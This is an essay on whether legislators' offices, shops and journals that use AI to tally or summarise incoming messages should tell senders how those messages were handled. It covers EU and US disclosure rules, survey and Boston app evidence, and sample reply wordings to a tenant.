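The newest disclosure rules, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. When the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in 2025, it included extra time for marking AI-generated content but did not propose changing the date for this duty.

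If the tenant types her message into a chat window on an office's website, Article 50 clearly covers the answer. If a staffer has a model draft an email and then sends it, the tenant is corresponding with the staffer, and this duty probably doesn't apply. An email that software writes and sends without staff involvement falls between the two but is closer to the chat window. Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, but a private acknowledgement isn't published.

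In the US, several states have laws about chatbots that people could mistake for humans, and they cover different situations:

- California's 2018 law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election.
- Utah requires a business to disclose generative AI in consumer transactions when a customer clearly asks, and requires some licensed professionals to volunteer it in high-risk exchanges.
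- Maine requires businesses to give notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think a chatbot is human.
- Another California law, from 2024, requires state agencies to label AI-generated messages about government services and benefits and to explain how to reach a human employee.

The last of these helps people who write to institutions most, because someone who suspects that software ignored her message can take it to a person. But that one covers agencies and benefits, so it wouldn't help the tenant with her letter to a legislator.

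### Who has no right to find out

The table shows what each rule gives the person who sent the message. "Consideration" here includes a duty to investigate or to decide a report diligently.

| Rule | AI disclosure | Handling disclosure | Consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10002 (voluntary) | No | Yes, for complaints | Yes, for complaints |
| FCA complaint rules | No | Yes: progress and a reasoned answer | Yes |
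| Housing Ombudsman's code | No | Yes: what the landlord understood, and a reasoned answer | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Yes, with the decision | Yes: receipt and the decision | Yes, but software may do it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Not specifically | Yes: a reasoned decision | Yes, under staff supervision |
| Morgan v. United States | No | No | Yes, in formal hearings |
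| US duty to respond to comments | No | Only through published answers to significant points | Yes |
| Gunning principles | No | No | Yes |
| EU and US rules on misleading omissions | Only if it matters to a consumer's decision | Only if it matters to a consumer's decision | No |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | No | No, but a false statement can lead to damages | No |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, in direct interactions | No | No |
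| US state chatbot laws | Yes, in some settings | No | No |

Complaint-handling standards and the law mostly require organisations to tell people how their messages were handled when those people have a dispute to settle. People who offer an opinion, an idea or a correction are entitled to much less. Officials must consider responses to a consultation, but they don't have to tell respondents whether they considered a particular response. A company doesn't have to do either for customers who send suggestions or post reviews, provided it doesn't mislead them about a purchase. Peer reviewers depend on what the journal or conference has promised them.

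Constituents who write to a US legislator about a bill are entitled to the least information about how their letters were handled. In Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight (1984), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional rights to speak and to petition don't oblige policymakers to listen or respond. The House and Senate have ethics rules for casework, which means helping constituents with federal agencies. *Congressional Constituent Service Inquiries* (Kealy, 2024) describes these rules as preventing members from trading help for contributions or putting improper pressure on officials. The rules don't entitle a constituent to any particular account of what the office did with her letter. Congress is also exempt from the federal freedom of information law, so she can't use it to demand the office's mail log.

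Some congressional offices are candid about casework even though they have no duty to be. Kealy quotes Representative Lori Trahan's website, which tells people with disability claims that officials will flag their case at her request and keep her updated, but that she can't overturn the agency's decision. Congressional staff often see managing expectations like this as a primary part of their job. An office could explain just as plainly how it handles mail about policy.

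Europeans have somewhat better options. Under the European Ombudsman's non-binding Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, EU institutions should acknowledge every letter within two weeks and name the official dealing with it, except when letters are abusive because of their number or repetition. Naming the official is a simple handling disclosure, and it applies to opinions as well as complaints. Data protection law lets people in the EU and UK ask an institution for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A British constituent could use this to find out that her MP's office had logged her as "housing, pro". But she would first have to suspect that there was something to ask about, and a warm reply makes that less likely.

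There is a reasonable case for leaving legislators out of such laws. Courts would be interfering in politics if they examined how an office reads its mail, and lawsuits over unanswered letters would take up staff time that people want spent on reading. Voters who dislike how a representative treats them can choose someone else, but only if they know how they are being treated. The constituent whose AI reply praised her 14-day deadline has been given the wrong idea about that.

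## What disclosure would cost and how it could be worded

No law requires a legislator's office to tell the tenant what it did with her letter, and the office can avoid deceiving her by confirming only that the letter arrived. So the argument for telling her has to depend on what she could do with the information and how an office should treat someone who wrote to it in good faith.

### What the tenant could do with the truth

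If the tenant had known that the office would only tally her letter, she could have sent one line and spent the evening on something more likely to have an effect.

Suppose 500 of the 5,000 people who write about the housing bill compose their own letters, at 45 minutes each. Together they spend 375 hours on text that the office turns into 500 database entries. Reading the letters at three minutes each would take 25 hours, which the office may not have. But a sentence on its website explaining how it handles letters could save constituents most of those 375 hours.

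What the tenant should do instead depends on the office. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017), a report for the Congressional Management Foundation, found that 94% of congressional staff said a constituent's visit would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided lawmaker. But 92% said the same of an individualised email, which is hard to reconcile with offices that log such emails as a topic and a side. The foundation mostly surveyed senior staff, who know what happens to the letters that reach them, while junior staff log the rest. So a personal letter may be one of the best things the tenant could send, or close to useless, and she can't tell which unless the office tells her.

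Professional advocates already know how to deal with this. A commentary in Roll Call (2015) advises them to keep emails to seven to ten sentences and save long policy arguments for the legislative assistant. Nobody had told the tenant to do this, so she put her long argument in the email.

Other senders have alternatives. A customer with a dispute can take it to an ombudsman, and someone who wants to add to a count can join a group that will bring in hundreds of others. But these alternatives favour people with time and confidence. In a 2025 survey, half of the 219 people who had contacted a member of Congress in the past year had sent an email, and only 10% had visited an office (Moses, Neblo and Minozzi, 2025, *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*). Someone who works nights may have written because she can't visit. Disclosure helps her less, but she can still save time by sending only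 one line.

Even a sender who would do nothing differently has some claim to be told how little her message counted. She gave the office her reasons and assumed that it would weigh them. If the office tries to keep her happy instead, it treats her as a customer. Neblo told Congress that citizens want to be partners in self-government, and that excellent customer service wouldn't satisfy them. An office that treats her as a partner can tell her that it doesn't have time to read her letter.

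This argument from respect has limits, because institutions don't owe every correspondent an explanation of how they handle messages. A person who clicked "send" on a campaign website has given the office little to respect or ignore. The argument is strongest for people who put in real work, especially if the institution asked them to.

### Would people stop writing?

Disclosure might convince people there is no point in contacting their representatives. Many already believe this. Moses and colleagues asked 782 Americans who had not contacted a member of Congress in the past year why they hadn't done so more often. About 41% said members don't care about the concerns of people like them, and 35% said the member's opinion wouldn't change. Yet 65% of all adults in the survey thought their own representatives were at least somewhat interested in what they had to say. A blunt notice about tallying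 could reduce that figure.

The same survey gives a reason to expect some people to write more. Among those who hadn't made contact, 37% said it was too difficult and 22% said it took too much time. If an office only counts letters, it can truthfully tell these people that one line is enough.

Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, is less hopeful. She worked for 18 months for a British MP whose office sent everyone an automatic reply explaining that mass campaign emails would wait longer for an answer. Constituents often thought the deadline was too long, and Davey concludes that being clearer about priorities is risky when people are already losing interest in politics. But the complaint she reports was about the wait, which would have been just as long if the office hadn't mentioned it. She doesn't report that anyone stopped writing, and her larger complaint is that correspondence keeps growing.

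### What happened when Boston showed its work

The best evidence on how people respond when a government shows them what it did with their requests comes from Boston. Residents there used a phone app to report potholes, graffiti and broken street lights. When a crew finished a job, the resident got a notice that the city had closed the request. From September 2014, some residents also got a photograph of the repair or of the workers who did it.

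Buell, Porter and Norton (2021), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, found that people who received photographs then submitted 60% more requests over the next 13 months than people who didn't, and in 38% more categories. The increase lasted 11 months. An earlier version, Buell, Porter and Norton (2017), covers 21,786 users and reports a rise of about 0.4 requests a month.

Residents got a photograph if the crew happened to upload one, so the photographs were not randomly assigned. The researchers compared each user's reports before and after the first photograph and adjusted for monthly changes across the city. But a resident whose street is deteriorating will report more problems and also have more chances to get a photograph, which could account for some of the increase.

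A smaller experiment randomly assigned 125 people from the Boston area to see one of three versions of a website about these requests. The first gave only totals. The second added a map of the requests that residents had made, and the city had closed, the day before. The third also mapped the large backlog of requests that the city hadn't dealt with. People who saw the map without the backlog were 14% more trusting and 12% more supportive of government than those who saw only totals. People who saw the backlog were no more or less trusting than the totals group, but with roughly 42 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall in trust.

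An office that tells the tenant about its tally is showing her something closer to the backlog than to a filled pothole. The data from the app suggest some caution here too. In the 2017 analysis, the effect of photographs depended on *p*, the share of a user's requests that the city had resolved. Leaving aside a temporary jump in the first month, the fitted change in monthly requests was

−6.98 + 18.07*p* − 10.76*p*²

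This is zero at about *p* = 0.6, positive above that and negative below it. So among people whom the city had mostly let down, photographs were associated with fewer requests. But only 3% of the users who received photographs were below 0.6, so the negative part of the curve is based on very few people.

The study therefore supports showing people the work an institution has done for them. It offers little evidence that admitting that messages are tallied will make people keener to write, and only weak evidence that it won't discourage them. Requests also differ from opinions, because a resident who asks for a hole to be filled can see when it has been. For the tenant, the nearest equivalent would be seeing her 14-day deadline in the text of an amendment.

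### Letters that AI makes look personal

If an office announces that it reads personal letters but merely counts form letters, campaigners can use AI to turn one form letter into a thousand personal ones, each describing a different landlord.

Suppose an office gets 1,250 emails a week. Staff read the 250 individual letters in full, which takes 12.5 hours. If AI rewrites 200 of the other 1,000 so well that staff can't tell them from individual letters, the reading takes 22.5 hours, and the 250 original letters get less attention.

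Secrecy wouldn't prevent this for long, because organised groups already know what offices prefer. CAI, an American association for homeowners' associations and condominiums, told its members that form emails were half as influential as individual ones. Roll Call published similar figures in 2015 and urged professionals to get their supporters to personalise their messages. Secrecy mostly keeps this information from people who write alone. AI-assisted mail is also growing without disclosure, as Thomas reported from Newport, and one staffer quoted by Davey estimates that half of the emails to their office contain AI text.

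The incentive to game the system also exists only where an office treats the two kinds of letter differently. Campaigners gain nothing by disguising their letters to an office that tallies everything, so that office can safely disclose the tally. An office that does read personal letters risks encouraging disguised ones, but it can limit what it reveals. It can say that staff look for first-hand experience and for mistakes in a bill, and keep private the rules its software uses to find them. Tim Loughton, a former British MP, did something like this on his website, telling constituents that he much preferred letters with personal examples of why an issue mattered to them. AI can invent such examples, so an office that plans to rely on one should phone the sender first, which is good practice anyway.

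### Grief, small print and the weight of a count

Suppose a widower writes to an office about the care home where his wife died, and the office truthfully replies that it has added him to the count in favour of more inspections. He would be right to find this reply appalling.

A warm reply that hides the tally is kinder for only about a week. If it tells him how moved everyone was, he may wait for a call that never comes. Changing how the office handles his letter would be better. Software that can write a sympathetic paragraph about his wife can also flag the letter for a person, and the reply can then be short: "This is an automatic reply to confirm that your letter arrived. A member of staff will read it and write to you by Friday." The office has to make sure that someone reads the letter and writes to him by then.

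Software will miss some of these letters, particularly when people write drily about terrible things, so the standard reply should be one a grieving person could bear to read. It can leave out the cheerful tone and give a phone number that someone answers. A notice on the contact page also helps, because the widower would see it before writing about his wife.

Many people will skip a disclosure, and some participants in the study of AI labels on news articles overlooked theirs despite instructions to read it. That is a good reason to keep the disclosure to a single sentence near the top. The sentence is still worth including, because if one in ten of the 5,000 senders reads it, 500 people learn something useful, and a journalist or tenants' group needs to read it only once to hold the office to it. A bigger danger is that the office will treat a notice in small print as permission to write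 whatever it likes above it. If the letter spends three paragraphs on how carefully the representative considered the tenant's story, a footer about tallying won't correct that impression.

Disclosure can also make a message sound less important than it is. "We only counted your letter" suggests that the letter was wasted, but counts can matter. The campaign group Best for Britain tells supporters that MPs notice and are influenced by the number of emails on a subject, even when they don't answer each one. The group has an interest in its supporters believing this, but Saxby, another former MP, wrote on her website that standard emails gave her a good idea of how passionately people felt. In the survey that Roll Call cites, 51% of congressional staff said form emails had some or a lot of influence.

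The solution is to explain what the count is for. A sender who reads "The representative sees the totals every Friday" learns that her message did something and isn't led to think it did more. The sentence has to be true, though, and only half of the House offices in Abernathy's survey shared their mail reports with the member.

### Going first

If two legislators in neighbouring districts both tally their mail, the one who admits it will probably look worse than the one whose chatbot tells everyone how much their stories meant to the office.

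Economists have an argument that silence should eventually give the second legislator away. Imagine four offices that read 80%, 40%, 10% and 2% of their letters. If all four keep quiet, a well-informed voter assumes that each reads the average, 33%, so the office that reads 80% gains by publishing its figure. The average for the other three is then about 17%, so the office that reads 40% gains by publishing too. The average for the last two is 6%, so the office that reads 10% also publishes. Only the office that reads 2% is still silent, and voters can infer that its figure is the lowest.

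This works only if people believe the figures and notice who hasn't published any. Constituents have one representative in the House and rarely see what people in neighbouring districts get, so the process may never start. An honest office therefore has good reason to want a common rule. The House could put the same question on every member's contact page ("Who reads messages about bills?") and publish the answers side by side. Davey wants MPs, the Speaker and the body that sets MPs' budgets to jointly tell the public that Parliament can't absorb ever more requests. A trade association could do the same for companies.

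Some British MPs have posted such notices without waiting for others to do so. Gilbert, whose office gets over 400 emails a week, tells constituents to expect a reply to an individual email within 10 days and to a campaign email within 28. The MP Rebecca Harris says she doesn't answer campaign emails individually because she puts casework first, and she posts her views online instead. These notices are mild, since few people expect a personal answer to a form email. Posting a similar notice about the letters people write themselves would take more courage.

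### When to tell people

An institution can disclose handling before people write, when it acknowledges the message, when somebody asks, or after the decision.

| Form of disclosure | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General notice before people write | Saves wasted effort | People who email directly or use a campaign website may never see it |
| Line in each acknowledgement | Reaches everyone who gets a reply, and can fit the message | Arrives after the sender has done the work |
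| Answer only when asked | Adds nothing to ordinary replies | Helps only people who already suspect something |
| Later report on what the messages changed | Can describe influence as well as handling | Usually arrives too late for the sender to try elsewhere |

The notice and the line in the acknowledgement complement each other. About a fifth of the people in the 2025 survey who had contacted Congress did so through a third-party platform, such as an advocacy website, and would have missed a notice on the member's own page. The acknowledgement can still reach them before the vote.

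Any institution should at least answer honestly when people ask how much their messages counted. But if it does only that, the information reaches people suspicious enough to ask, such as lobbyists, and not first-time writers, who don't think to ask.

Senders can learn whether they made a difference only from a later report. For a consultation, the report could list the changes that officials made, the points that prompted them, and the serious points they rejected, with reasons. Neblo argues that when members explain their actions, even citizens who still disagree will trust them more. However, offices may be tempted to report only the successes, for example by describing the one word they changed after receiving 5,000 letters.

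Institutions should also be careful about promising a report to each sender. In a British test that PoliticsHome describes, 63% of the MPs contacted sent a holding reply, but only 46% sent a substantive one. Publishing one report for everybody is easier than keeping 5,000 individual promises.

### Four replies to the tenant

Suppose the office logs each letter's topic and which side it takes, and gives the representative the totals each Friday. Staff read one letter in fifty, chosen at random. An aide who works on housing takes calls on weekday mornings. The office could send the tenant any of the four replies below.

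> Thank you for sharing your views on the housing bill. Hearing from constituents is so important to us, and your voice matters.

This wording is defensible, since the representative does see the count. But it will probably leave the constituent thinking that her reasons count too, and it tells her nothing she can use. Its pleasant tone becomes tiresome by the third time. In an older survey cited in eWeek's *E-Mailing Congress for No Reason*, the most common reason constituents gave for being unhappy with a lawmaker's response was that it didn't address their concerns (64%).

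> Thank you for your letter about the housing bill. We receive so much mail that we cannot respond to every point you raise.

This reply sounds more candid, and every word is true. But it suggests that somebody read her points and just didn't have time to answer them. It may mislead her more than the first reply, because an admission of failure is easy to trust. She does at least learn not to expect a detailed answer.

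> This is an automatic reply. We have counted your letter in favour of the housing bill. Staff read roughly one letter in fifty, so probably nobody will read yours.

With this reply, she knows what happened and can decide whether to try again elsewhere. It is also short enough to read on a phone, but it sounds curt because it rules out one option and offers no other. If the vote is next week, it is still better than either of the polite replies.

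> This is an automatic reply. We have counted your letter in favour of the housing bill, and the representative will see the totals on Friday, before the vote on the 14th. The count doesn't include your reasons or your idea of a 14-day deadline, and staff read only about one letter in fifty. You can explain the idea to our housing aide, who takes calls on weekday mornings at the number below. Thank you for writing.

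This version is the most useful, and kinder than the third even though it contains more bad news. It mentions her idea without flattering her, and uses it to tell her exactly what the office left out. But it becomes false if the aide goes on holiday or the date of the vote changes.

Disclosure could also take up staff time. If 100 of the 500 people who wrote their own letters phone for ten minutes each, the aide will spend about 17 hours on the phone, compared with 25 hours to read all 500 letters. The callers will be the people who care most, so the time may be well spent, but an office shouldn't invite calls if it doesn't have the staff time to take them.

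The tenant might also ask why the software picks out her 14-day deadline for the reply but doesn't put it in the record, which it could do. In writing the honest version, the office may notice that it can improve the handling at almost no cost by having the software list specific proposals for the aide to look through. The reply could then describe that process instead.

### Harder cases

When someone clicks a button on a campaign website to send her representative a form email about a bill, a one-sentence reply is enough: "We have added you to the count in favour of H.R. X." This matches what she expected, whereas a tailored AI letter would suggest attention that she didn't get. Naming the bill and the side also lets anyone whose name was misused object. Fitch and colleagues found that 47% of congressional staff believed most campaigns of identical messages were sent without the constituent's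 knowledge or approval.

A customer returned a coat three weeks ago and complains that the shop hasn't refunded her £60. She needs to know whether the shop has opened a case, when it will decide, and how to reach a person if software gets it wrong. "Thank you for your feedback" would treat her complaint as an opinion and tell her none of this. If the shop only adds her complaint to a monthly total, telling her so doesn't put things right, because the shop still owes her an answer and probably £60. But telling her promptly does help, because card companies set time limits for disputing a payment, and a soothing reply could keep her waiting until the limit has passed.

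Maria loses little if the seller's software ignores her one-star review of the blender with the cracked lid, because the review still warns other shoppers. The seller can leave it unanswered, or have the AI reply with a link for ordering a new lid, without an empty promise to tell the team. It doesn't have to post "Nobody here reads these reviews", which no seller would do. But a cracked lid over spinning blades may be dangerous, so if the software can recognise the problem well enough to apologise for it, the company should have it send the report to whoever handles product safety.

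The peer reviewer has the strongest claim of the four, because a journal asked for her report and the editor then read only an AI digest of it. If she found that a proof fails on page 12 and the digest mentions only "some concerns about the proofs", the editor might accept a paper whose main result is false.

Lack of time is a weak excuse, since an editor could read three reports in about an hour. If the journal uses digests anyway, it should say so when it invites reviewers. A reviewer could then decline, or put a fatal error in the first sentence of her report. The journal should also send her its summary of her report before the editor decides, so that she can correct it. Checking a paragraph would take her five minutes. A thank-you note that mentions her "insightful comments on the proofs" would not get the mistake on page 12 corrected.
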